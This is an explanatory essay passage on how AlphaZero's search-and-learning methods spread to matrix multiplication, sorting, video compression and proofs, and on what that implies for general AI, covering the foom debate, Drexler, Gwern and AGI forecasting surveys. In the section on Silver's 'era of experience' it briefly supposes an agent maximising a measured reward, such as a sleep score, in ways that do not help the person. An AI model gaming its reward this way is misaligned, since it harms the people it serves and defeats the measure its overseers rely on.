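The next advance on 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers came in 2025, when DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a different kind of program, found a method with 48 multiplications that works for all complex numbers, including ordinary ones. Hassabis compares the way AlphaEvolve explores computer code to AlphaGo's search for moves. But AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini models to write its candidate programs, so most of the knowledge it draws on comes from general-purpose training.

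### Sorting, video and proofs

AlphaDev applied the same idea to sorting lists. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, treated the search for a better sorting routine as a one-player game. Each move adds a machine instruction to a short program, and the score depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. AlphaDev searches and learns from its own games as AlphaZero does, but uses a new network that takes as input the program so far and the state of the processor. Its routines for sorting a few items went into a C++ standard library. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

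Google DeepMind writes on its undated page that computers now use the new sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication algorithms "trillions of times a day". Mankowitz and colleagues open with the same figure, but they use it for sorting and hashing in general, to explain why faster routines would be valuable. Their figure does not measure how often anyone runs AlphaTensor's discoveries.

MuZero's main practical use has been in video compression. Silver told Fortune in 2020 that early experiments suggested a possible 5% saving in bandwidth (Kahn, 2020, *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I*). A video encoder has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame without exceeding a limit on the total size. In a 2022 DeepMind paper, Mandhane and colleagues used a version of MuZero to make this decision. Video compression has no winner, so they scored the agent +1 if it did better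 on a video than its own recent attempts and −1 if it did worse. The resulting files were about 6% smaller on average than those from the standard method, at the same measured quality. In a trial on part of YouTube's traffic, the saving was about 4%.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Hassabis describes it as a combination of language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Each move is a step in a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete. The language model is the largest new part, and it lets AlphaProof start with knowledge from human writing instead of random weights.

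In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program called AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had nine hours in all. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, so even this system relied partly on new training for each hard task.

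### Was it one algorithm, and did it solve real problems?

The claim about discovering knowledge has held up well. AlphaTensor found previously unknown mathematical methods, and AlphaDev found routines that programmers adopted. Both used AlphaZero's central idea, search guided by a network that learns from the search's results.

The claim of "a single algorithm" is harder to defend. AlphaZero moved from chess to shogi with new encodings and a few changed settings, but moving to matrix multiplication required a new type of network, a new source of training examples and a new way of handling moves. This was "significant human effort" by the standard that Silver and colleagues applied to chess engines in 2017. It is more accurate to credit DeepMind with a reusable design from which experts can build a strong program for a new problem.

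The settings are also less varied than they seem. Matrix methods, sorting routines and proofs all have an exact test of success that a computer can run as often as needed. For video compression, researchers had to invent a contest, but file size and picture quality are also measurable. Domingos was therefore right about what makes games unusual but too pessimistic about whether AlphaZero's ideas would work outside them, since the ideas spread to problems that researchers could turn into games.

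People outside DeepMind could also reuse the design. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had already applied AlphaZero to problems in chemistry and quantum physics. In December 2020, the US Air Force tested a program that controlled a U-2 spy plane's radar during a training mission. According to Kahn, the Air Force had drawn on what DeepMind published about MuZero, and DeepMind learned of the project from the news.

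The promise of "general purpose learning systems" for scientific problems has fared less well. DeepMind's greatest scientific success, AlphaFold, owes little to the game players' methods. Kahn noted in 2020 that the protein research had "so far not relied on the techniques" from DeepMind's work on games. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already measured. The 2018 announcement mentions AlphaFold alongside AlphaZero as a reason for confidence, and Hassabis presents it as a consequence of AlphaGo's victory. That victory may have persuaded DeepMind to attempt the protein problem.

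The use of AlphaZero and MuZero in robotics and industry remains a hope. Google DeepMind's undated page still describes the two programs as "paving the way" to such uses, in nearly the same words as in 2020. The programs that did solve real problems are what Hassabis calls "highly specialized" scientific models, and he argues that the largest scientific problems will need general systems. He in effect concedes that AlphaZero and its successors alone did not produce the general-purpose system of the 2018 announcement.

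### Slightly modified tasks

DeepMind's claim about modified tasks was the weakest of the three. DeepMind described a weakness of trained systems, then presented as progress an algorithm that trains a new system for each task. None of AlphaZero's three networks had to play a modified version of its game, so each could still fail completely if a rule changed.

On a charitable reading, the "system" that must cope with a modified task includes DeepMind's researchers and their computers, and in that sense AlphaZero was a large step. Before AlphaZero, experts needed years to develop new rules of thumb when moving from chess to shogi. Afterwards, the move took a new simulator and some hours of computing, and the study of nine chess variants showed how convenient that could be.

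The announcement, however, contrasts mastery of "specific skills" with flexible systems that "generalise to new situations", and most readers would take this to mean a trained system. On that reading, the later transfer experiments count against the claim, because networks trained in AlphaZero's style usually failed after a game's goal changed until they were trained further. KataGo copes with some rule changes, but only because its training included them, which AlphaZero's did not.

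In its 2018 announcement, DeepMind wrote that AlphaZero could master "potentially any perfect information game", meaning any game in which both players see everything. Hassabis dropped the "potentially" in his 2026 anniversary essay, writing that AlphaZero had taught itself "to master any 2-player perfect information game", though its main results still cover three games. Nim, a children's game in which players take counters from heaps, is a plausible counterexample. In *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Zhou and Riis found that programs in AlphaZero's style have great trouble with larger versions of it. A short calculation gives perfect play in Nim, but it depends on the exact number of counters in every heap, and neural networks are poor at learning such patterns.

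### From reward to Gemini

*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, offered a theory behind the approach. It proposed that an agent trying to maximise reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities because each helps it gain reward. For example, a squirrel that needs food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. AlphaZero is another of the paper's examples. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, while AlphaZero learned all of them by trying to win.

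Unlike AlphaZero's results, this theory concerns a single agent. The four researchers describe an agent that learns to generalise from one long stream of experience in one complex world, without separate tasks or training runs. AlphaZero supports the idea that one reward can produce many skills within a game. It offers no evidence that one reward can produce skills as different as chess and conversation, because none of its games requires conversation. The paper also gives no guarantee of how much experience such an agent would need, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce a squirrel's abilities.

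DeepMind soon put more of its effort into single networks for many tasks, such as Gato in 2022. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the new organisation's central project was Gemini. Hassabis told *Wired* that June that Gemini would combine strengths of AlphaGo-type systems with the language abilities of large models.

By April 2025 DeepMind's researchers were no longer using the game-playing programs as examples of generality. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop improving at human level. It notes first that programs are already superhuman at several individual tasks, citing the results in Go and shogi, and second that there is a trend toward "more generalist, flexible systems", citing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, OpenAI's o1 and other language models, which can often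 perform a task without additional training for it. Legg, whose definition of intelligence stressed a wide range of environments, co-wrote the paper. Its classification agrees with Togelius that AlphaZero showed how good a program could become at one thing and that the flexible systems came from elsewhere.

In an essay of March 2026, Hassabis proposes that three ingredients will be critical for AGI: Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools. The tools would remain specialised, and a general model would decide when to use them. For instance, it could call AlphaFold when it needs the structure of a protein. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis has since stepped back and that Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads Google's AI work from California.

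Other writers at Google have moved further from the idea of one all-round player. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Generality would then belong to the group, as it did with the bundle of game specialists, though these agents could cooperate. In 2018 DeepMind had hoped for general-purpose systems "one day". In November 2026 its institute published *What comes after AGI?*, in which Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, discusses four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

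### What today's models owe to AlphaZero

AlphaZero and its successors arguably did contribute to general-purpose AI after all, through the way models learn to reason. A network that only imitates people is unlikely to become better than they are. AlphaZero showed on a large scale how to get past that limit by using extra computation to find a better answer than the network's first guess, judging that answer by the actual outcome, and training the network on the result.

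Today's leading models learn in a similar way in the second stage of their training, when they work on problems with checkable answers. They can learn without an example of every step, just as AlphaZero learned to attack a king without being shown how.

Language models also gain from thinking for longer, as the game players did, and companies now sell the same model at several levels of effort. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's strength at Go rose by more than 1,000 Elo points when it had 50 seconds per move instead of a tenth of a second. A player with a 1,000-point advantage would expect to score about 997 points from 1,000 games.

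DeepMind's own researchers connect AlphaGo and its successors to today's general models. Shah and colleagues name learning and search as the two central mechanisms of current AI, citing large language models and AlphaGo as examples. Hassabis writes that AlphaProof laid the foundation for the company's most capable general models, and that the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In 2025, a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, using an approach he describes as inspired by AlphaGo. This general model surpassed what AlphaProof, a specialist system, had achieved a year earlier. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit.

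Hassabis does not specify which techniques Gemini uses, so it is hard to say how much of this actually comes from the game-playing programs rather than just resembling them. Reinforcement learning and self-play are much older than DeepMind. Arthur Samuel's draughts program learned by playing against itself in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached expert level that way in the 1990s. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto described the game-playing programs' methods to Quanta Magazine as "almost a blast from the past", with more computation.

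Reasoning models also search differently, usually by writing one long chain of thought in which they may go back and correct a mistake. They do not normally build a tree and count visits to each branch. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to use Monte Carlo tree search for its R1 model, citing AlphaGo and AlphaZero as the inspiration, and reported in 2025 that it had not worked well. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and the researchers could not train a value network reliable enough to guide the search. DeepSeek instead trained R1 to reason through simpler reinforcement learning.

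Most importantly, these models can discuss law, write software and play chess because they first learned from human writing, whereas AlphaZero was designed to learn without human examples. The most defensible claim is that AlphaZero's line of research helped general models become strong reasoners but did not make them general.

### Silver's bet on experience

Silver thinks that dependence on human writing will limit AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton describe three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, agents such as AlphaZero learned from their own play. In the era of human data, AI became far more general through language models but lost the ability to discover knowledge for itself. In the coming era of experience, they expect agents to learn mostly by acting in the world over months or years. They cite AlphaProof as an early sign of this era. It started with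 about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge in the essay that agents of AlphaZero's period did not move from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, much as Domingos had predicted. They propose taking rewards from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fitter could use their heart rate and hours of sleep, and one that teaches a language could use exam results. The user's feedback would adjust how much each measurement counts.

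This reduces Domingos's problem but does not remove it. A sleep tracker can supply a number every morning, but an agent that maximises the number may raise it in ways that do not help the sleeper, much as Tay found a way to raise engagement. The proposal relies on people noticing and correcting such failures in time.

Silver left DeepMind and launched a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, in early 2026 to pursue the idea. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Four of the six new "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind, including Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the learning rule DiscoRL and will run reinforcement learning at the company.

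In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as having "grand ambitions and no product" at the time. The investment in Ineffable shows that some wealthy investors expect AlphaZero's approach to extend well beyond games. Technical evidence for this would be a single agent that became competent at many open-ended tasks mainly through its own experience, and Ineffable has not yet shown one.

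## What one algorithm mastering many games says about the arrival of general AI

Some people took the results of AlphaZero and MuZero as a sign that general AI was near, while others thought the results had no bearing on it. Both sides mostly agreed about what the programs could do but disagreed about whether a method that masters many tasks one at a time brings general AI any closer.

### Two arguments from the same results

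The optimistic argument has three premises. ("Optimistic" here only means expecting general AI soon, and some people who expect it soon also fear it.)

1. One algorithm, with little change, mastered several different games.
2. Algorithms of this kind will master more and more tasks, until they cover most of the work that people are paid for.
3. Mastering all those tasks separately either amounts to general AI or converts cheaply into one agent that can do them all.

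If all three are true, general AI will arrive once researchers have extended the method far enough. The sceptical argument has two premises:

1. Each agent that the algorithm produces is narrow.
2. General AI requires one broad agent.

Sceptics conclude that the results are no evidence about when general AI will arrive.

One algorithm did master many games, though MuZero needed some changes between board games and Atari, and each trained network was clearly narrow. It doesn't follow that these results give no reason to expect general AI. A jet engine on a test stand can't carry passengers, but anyone who saw one running in 1937 had good reason to expect jet aircraft.

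Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what is missing. Let H be the claim that researchers will build one broad agent within 20 years, and E the news that one algorithm has mastered several games. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

Suppose someone gives H a 20% probability and thinks news like E has a 60% chance of appearing if H is true and a 40% chance if it is false. On seeing E, they should raise their probability to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%. If they thought E equally likely either way, they should stay at 20%. A sceptic who says AlphaZero is no evidence therefore has to argue that its success was just as likely if broad agents are far off as if they are near, and the fact that its networks are narrow doesn't establish that.

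### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about "foom", their word for a single AI rapidly becoming more capable than the rest of the world put together. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written in October 2017, a few weeks before AlphaZero appeared, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side, although that program had mastered only Go.

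Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be saying that AI systems would improve mainly by accumulating knowledge of each field and by combining specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero did neither. Its design was simpler than that of the original AlphaGo, and centuries of human Go knowledge were "entirely discarded by AlphaGo Zero with a subsequent performance improvement". Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any person in about two years, without an AI improving itself.

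Yudkowsky wrote that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI," because people have some ability that makes them much more general. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field even for systems with that ability, it should look at least as slow for systems without it, and in Go it had not. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, whereas the real world is full of facts that are hard to learn. He answered that people needed centuries to learn Go under the same favourable conditions. He wrote that anyone who relied on this difference between Go and the real world should state it as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

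Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that perform better than people. For example, programs sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone could by hand, whatever the field. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and doubted that it was "the last such tool we will need". Most real software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of any system as broad as the world economy. He wrote that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

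In the discussion that followed, Hanson described the news as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. In terms of Bayes' rule, he thought E was almost equally likely whether or not H was true, since new tools appear occasionally either way.

Hanson's comparison with sorting is a good one. A sorting routine works on any list, so it is perfectly general over a very large class of problems, yet nobody takes it as a sign of general AI. Generality over a class is informative only if the class is varied in the right way. But Hanson's count of tools gives a sorting routine and AlphaZero's method the same weight, even though they differ in how much they leave for people to do. Moving AlphaZero's method from chess to shogi took little work, whereas no small change would turn a sorting routine into a shogi player.

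One reader who leaned toward Hanson's view named two findings that would change their mind: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The reader wrote that AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a record but was a single data point.

From the evidence available in 2017, Yudkowsky had shown that a simple method can make a large body of human knowledge unnecessary when a program can easily generate its own experience, but not what happens when experience is hard to obtain.

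### Which tasks can a program practise?

The difficulty of gathering experience is also the main reason to doubt that such algorithms will spread to most valuable work. AlphaZero's successors have moved beyond games mostly to problems where a computer can score an attempt exactly and try again immediately.

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. He compared this with electricity, a general and powerful technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to handle a new task with little or no training on it. He gave programs that play Go or StarCraft as examples of the first approach, and GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020, as examples of the second. He argued that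 people also rely on generalisation, because neither evolution nor childhood trained us on the jobs we do as adults.

Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He expected it to struggle with jobs such as running a company. A chief executive's decisions depend on the firm's industry, size, culture and competitors, on governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that well enough to train an AI on it, and there are too few chief executives to learn from.

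AlphaZero's way of learning would be hard to apply to a task such as running a company. It played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, or roughly 1,400 per second. If one attempt at running a company lasted only a year, the same number of attempts would take a combined 44 million years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in an essay contest that defined AGI as AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. They gave a 60% chance that someone would invent suitable algorithms by 2043 and, if so, a 40% chance that someone would also find a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They argue that many skills take people years to learn and depend on feedback that arrives one step at a time, so faster learning would need new kinds of simulation or a way to learn from many attempts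 at once.

Their final estimate, 0.4%, is the product of ten such probabilities, and they concede that multiplying ten numbers almost guarantees a low result. If slow learning were certain to be solved, the estimate would rise only to 1%. They are more pessimistic about the price of running the system than about slow learning, and give a 16% chance that the price would fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker.

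The premise about valuable work is the weakest part of the optimistic argument if "algorithms of this kind" means methods that learn each task from scratch. It is more plausible if the phrase includes methods that carry knowledge from one task to another, but then AlphaZero and MuZero are poor evidence for it, because their networks carried nothing over from one game to another.

### Could many specialists do the work of a general AI?

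Under the last premise of the optimistic argument, there are two routes from mastering tasks separately to general AI, one of which requires no broad agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, defended this idea most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

Drexler starts from an ambiguity in the word "intelligent". We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, though the child can do very little, and we call an expert intelligent for what they can already do. In people, the ability to learn and existing skill go together so closely that we rarely need to distinguish them. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. In AI the separation is routine, since a company can train a system and then release a fixed version that no longer learns. Chollet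 later made a similar distinction between an intelligent system and the skill programs it produces.

From this, Drexler concludes that general intelligence is best understood as the ability to develop new capabilities. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. If a company's tools could produce a competent system for any task a customer described, the company would offer everything people want from general AI, even if none of its products were general. The tools could also build a broad agent, but Drexler doubts that it would be uniquely valuable.

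Drexler argues that AI could have the economic effects of general AI if every task had some system competent at it, even if no single system were competent at every task. He applies the same reasoning to AI research. Designing chips, writing benchmarks, improving training algorithms and talking to customers are loosely connected tasks, and none of them requires competence at everything. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any single machine that rewrites itself.

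The human economy is partial evidence that a collection of specialists can amount to general AI. It produces surgery, bridges and tax returns, although no single person could supply all three. But each worker can also read an unfamiliar instruction, notice that a colleague has misunderstood, or learn a different job. A collection of AlphaZero-style specialists would lack these shared abilities. Someone or something would have to notice each new task, describe it, choose how to score it and combine the result with everything else. If people did this work, the system would not fully replace them, and software that could do it would start to look like a broad agent itself.

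Drexler answers that more software services, each with a limited purpose, could do this work. Ngo doubted that the approach would scale as far as Drexler thought. A chief executive's job would be hard to divide among such services because every part of it depends on the same knowledge of the company and the world.

The other route is to merge the specialists into one agent. DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to copy hundreds of specialists, with some loss of skill. A large company might be able to pay for training the specialists. Suppose there were 10,000 valuable tasks, each as easy to set up as chess and each needing nine hours on a cluster like AlphaZero's. One cluster would need a little over ten years, and ten clusters would need about one. Building 10,000 simulators with trustworthy scores would be much harder, and nobody knows how to build one for a job like running a company.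 The merged agent would also need training for each new task, unless something it learned from the first 10,000 carried over.

### Gwern and the scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is about whether a network trained on enough different things starts to generalise. It appeared soon after GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text but could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

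Gwern describes two views of how research would reach AGI and attributes one of them, the "weak" scaling hypothesis, to DeepMind. On this view, researchers must find the right algorithm for each of the brain's abilities, such as memory, exploration and planning, one at a time. Each part improves with more computing power, but people have to invent the parts and assemble them. AlphaZero would be one successful part. Gwern guessed that completing the whole programme would take another decade or two.

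The "strong" scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to OpenAI, is that researchers need only one architecture that keeps improving with size. If they train ever larger versions of it on ever more varied data, complicated abilities would appear because they are the easiest way to do well on all of it.

Gwern argues that text prediction could have this effect because of the last small errors a model has to eliminate. A network first learns which letters are common, then which words are, then which words occur together, and each step greatly lowers its average error. The remaining errors are rare and hard to correct. Using "he" where the sentence needs "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's average error, yet a reader notices at once. Gwern cites an estimate that people predict text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character, and estimates that the best models of the time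 were more than 0.4 bits worse. Those models still got causes, intentions and arguments wrong, and a model would have to get them right to close that gap.

Chess doesn't push a network toward breadth in the same way, because removing its last errors in chess only makes it better at chess. Gwern also mentions experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned each level separately and became worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle new ones. On this account, whether a network generalises depends on how varied its training is, and each AlphaZero network trained on only one game.

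His essay compares the computation used to train two systems, which bears directly on the two kinds of generality. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), and AlphaGo Zero took an estimated 1,860. About twice the computation that produced a superhuman player of one game was therefore enough to produce a network that could attempt almost any text-based task, though it was far from superhuman at most of them.

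Gwern admitted that the argument from prediction had never convinced him before he saw it work. Many methods would produce intelligence in theory, given impossible amounts of computing power, and he had seen no proof that prediction was different.

### Which expectations held up

Ngo and Gwern came closest. General AI systems grew out of networks first trained on a huge variety of human writing, and they handle new tasks mostly without retraining. In 2020, Gwern asked whether people would soon be discussing a "MuZero-like" agent that learned thousands of tasks at once, such as coding, and had at its core a network trained on text, images and video. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes". He was judging his own prediction, and today's models do not usually plan with MuZero's tree search, but the combination he described is close to the one that OpenAI credits for GPT-6 Astra.

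Yudkowsky was right that simple methods could overtake systems full of specialised parts. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, observed that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used a standard architecture, and with enough computing power they beat more specialised programs without being fine-tuned. But the language models became this broad by learning from human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero had discarded. This fits Hanson's emphasis on the value of accumulated knowledge. No single laboratory has left the others behind, either. KataGo surpassed a replication of AlphaZero on modest hardware, and three companies now have models near the top of the game rankings.

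Hanson's estimate of centuries looks badly wrong. His view that broad systems would be complicated has held up better. The networks have a fairly uniform design, but companies surround them with memory, search and tools. ARC Prize found that changing the software around Astra raised its score on unfamiliar games considerably. Hanson's reader asked for growing ability without growing complexity, and the record on that test is mixed. The added parts are general, though, and nobody had to design a new set for each game, contrary to what Hanson's picture of complicated combinations would suggest.

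Drexler's sharp distinction between learning and competence describes current products well, since the weights of a released model stay fixed. It fits less well inside a conversation, where a fixed network can learn and perform at the same time, as Astra does when it works out the rules of a new game. Drexler also expected a wide range of specialised services, with broad agents as an optional product. So far, companies have instead built broad models first, and these models now write the specialised programs.

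AlphaZero is still relevant to the outcome, because its way of learning from the results of extra computation reappears in how models learn to reason. But someone who predicted in 2018 that general AI would come from extending AlphaZero to more games would have been following the wrong research.

### What the forecasters were asked

Forecasts of general AI depend on what counts as general AI, and the wording of a survey question often determines whether a collection of specialist systems would qualify. The longest-running series of expert surveys began in 2016, before AlphaZero, and its first results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reported a 2019 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reported answers that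 2,778 researchers gave in late 2023.

In early 2020, Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, opened a question about the first "weakly general AI". The table compares this question with the survey questions and the definition from the essay contest.

| Question | Decisive words | What would satisfy it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari milestone, 2016 survey | "all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | One algorithm with a separate network for each game | Zhang and colleagues count it as met in March 2020 |
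| High-level machine intelligence, 2016 and 2023 surveys | "unaided machines can accomplish every task" | Enough specialists | Not reached; 50% chance by 2047 in the 2023 survey |
| Full automation of labour, 2023 survey | "machines could be built" | Specialists that a company could build, even if it has not | Not reached; 50% chance by 2116 |
| Human-level machine intelligence, 2019 survey | "machines are collectively able" | Specialists taken together | 50% chance by 2060 in the 2019 survey |
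| AGI, 2023 essay contest | "quickly and affordably be trained" | One algorithm, if training is fast and cheap | Contest asked about 2043 |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | "a single unified software system" | One agent | Unresolved in early 2026 |

Only the Metaculus question requires a single agent. The Atari milestone requires a program that can "outperform professional game testers", and its rules bar knowledge of particular games but allow separate training for each. The median estimate from the 2016 respondents was 8.8 years, or early 2025. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human scores on all 57 of the usual Atari games in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. Like MuZero, it used a separately trained network for each game. MuZero would not have met the milestone, because it fell short of the human scores in six games.

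If the milestone had required one set of weights, none of the multi-game networks described earlier would have met it. Grace and colleagues kept all the old milestones in the 2023 survey, including any they considered achieved, so researchers were still estimating a date for a milestone that had arguably been met three years earlier.

The 2016 survey's second Atari milestone required beating human novices at half the games after only 20 minutes of play on each. This milestone also allows a separate agent for every game, but it limits how much each may practice. It therefore tests how efficiently an algorithm learns, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. In 2023 the respondents still expected the milestone to be met within ten years.

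The surveys also define a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could achieve it within a year, which counts a lab's staff and computers as part of what makes the machine possible. The question about automating labour goes further and is whether machines could be built for any given occupation. This has almost the same logical form as algorithmic generality, since it allows a different machine for each job. An optimist who thinks mastering each task separately is enough could accept all of these definitions unchanged.

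Even so, the researchers did not change their forecasts much after AlphaZero and MuZero. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. All three surveys used the same definition, which allowed for specialized systems. Researchers as a group seem to have treated one model that could attempt many tasks as much stronger evidence than one algorithm that had mastered many games.

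Other explanations are possible, since the surveys reached different people and much else happened in AI over those years. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey again three years later. The group's combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift could have been due to chance.

The forecasts are also very sensitive to wording. In 2023 the respondents put full automation of labour about 70 years later than high-level machine intelligence, though the two are nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Because wording shifts the dates this much, nobody can tell from them whether a respondent was imagining one agent or thousands.

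The respondents were too cautious about some individual tasks. They predicted that solving long-standing open problems in mathematics was 27 years away. Three years later, OpenAI reported that Astra, one general model, had helped solve some of these problems.

### What Metaculus means by "unified"

The Metaculus question requires one system to pass four tests that a typical college graduate could easily complete. It must hold a conversation well enough to win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people. It must score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. It must do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. It must also learn to play Montezuma's Revenge from the screen, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

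In the notation used earlier, the question requires one θ that is competent at all four tasks, so a system that fails any one of them does not qualify. Montezuma's Revenge was a good choice of task because it was among the hardest Atari games for learning programs.

Four specialists in one package would not count, because "unified" means that the system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays. This requirement makes the bundle from earlier much harder to pass off as one agent, but not impossible. A language model connected to a Montezuma's Revenge specialist, much as Queen's is to a chess network, might pass the explanation test. The judges would then have to decide whether two connected networks are one system.

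The question also has a loophole for unified systems. Someone could fine-tune one large language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge until it passed. It would be a single network with no separable parts, but the fine-tuning might have made it worse at everything else. Defenders of the question can reply that the conversation test is so broad that a system narrowed in this way would probably fail it. That defense relies mostly on one of the four tests.

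Metaculus has a harder AGI question, which also requires a single system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the site's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, before Astra appeared. According to the review, these criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, because a question must be narrow enough to have a checkable answer. A model may also be capable of passing for some time before anyone tests it under the stated conditions.

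### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

Optimists sometimes accuse sceptics of demanding something harder each time a program succeeds. In AlphaZero's case, the accusation would be that sceptics began to demand one agent that could do many tasks only after one algorithm had mastered several games.

The demand that one machine do everything is much older than AlphaZero. In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine, in a passage Drexler quotes, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence is based on a single agent's performance across every environment, and by then researchers in general game playing had begun testing single programs on unfamiliar games. In 2016 DeepMind's own researchers treated it as a failure when one network could not retain its skill at ten Atari games.

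Both sides of the foom debate also took the demand for granted in October 2017. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo was important evidence but wrote that it was not a general AI. Hanson asked how fast "one AI system" could improve across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. So Togelius was applying an established standard when he objected in 2018 that AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go.

But looser standards are at least as old as AlphaZero. The 2016 survey used the plural "machines", and the 2019 survey, which came after AlphaZero, made the plural more explicit by adding "collectively". Metaculus, a few months later, asked for a single system. Different people set different standards and mostly kept them. A particular critic could still have changed standards, for example by accepting "machines collectively" in 2016 and rejecting it in 2018, but showing that would take two statements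 by the same person.

Changing a test is also sometimes reasonable. The 2016 survey justified its Atari milestone by pointing to games such as Frostbite, which require planning toward intermediate goals. Some might have expected that only a broadly capable agent could master all the games, but Agent57 showed that 57 narrow ones were enough, so it would be odd to keep treating the milestone as a test of breadth. The fair way to change a test is to say what the old one failed to measure and set the new one before the next program takes it.

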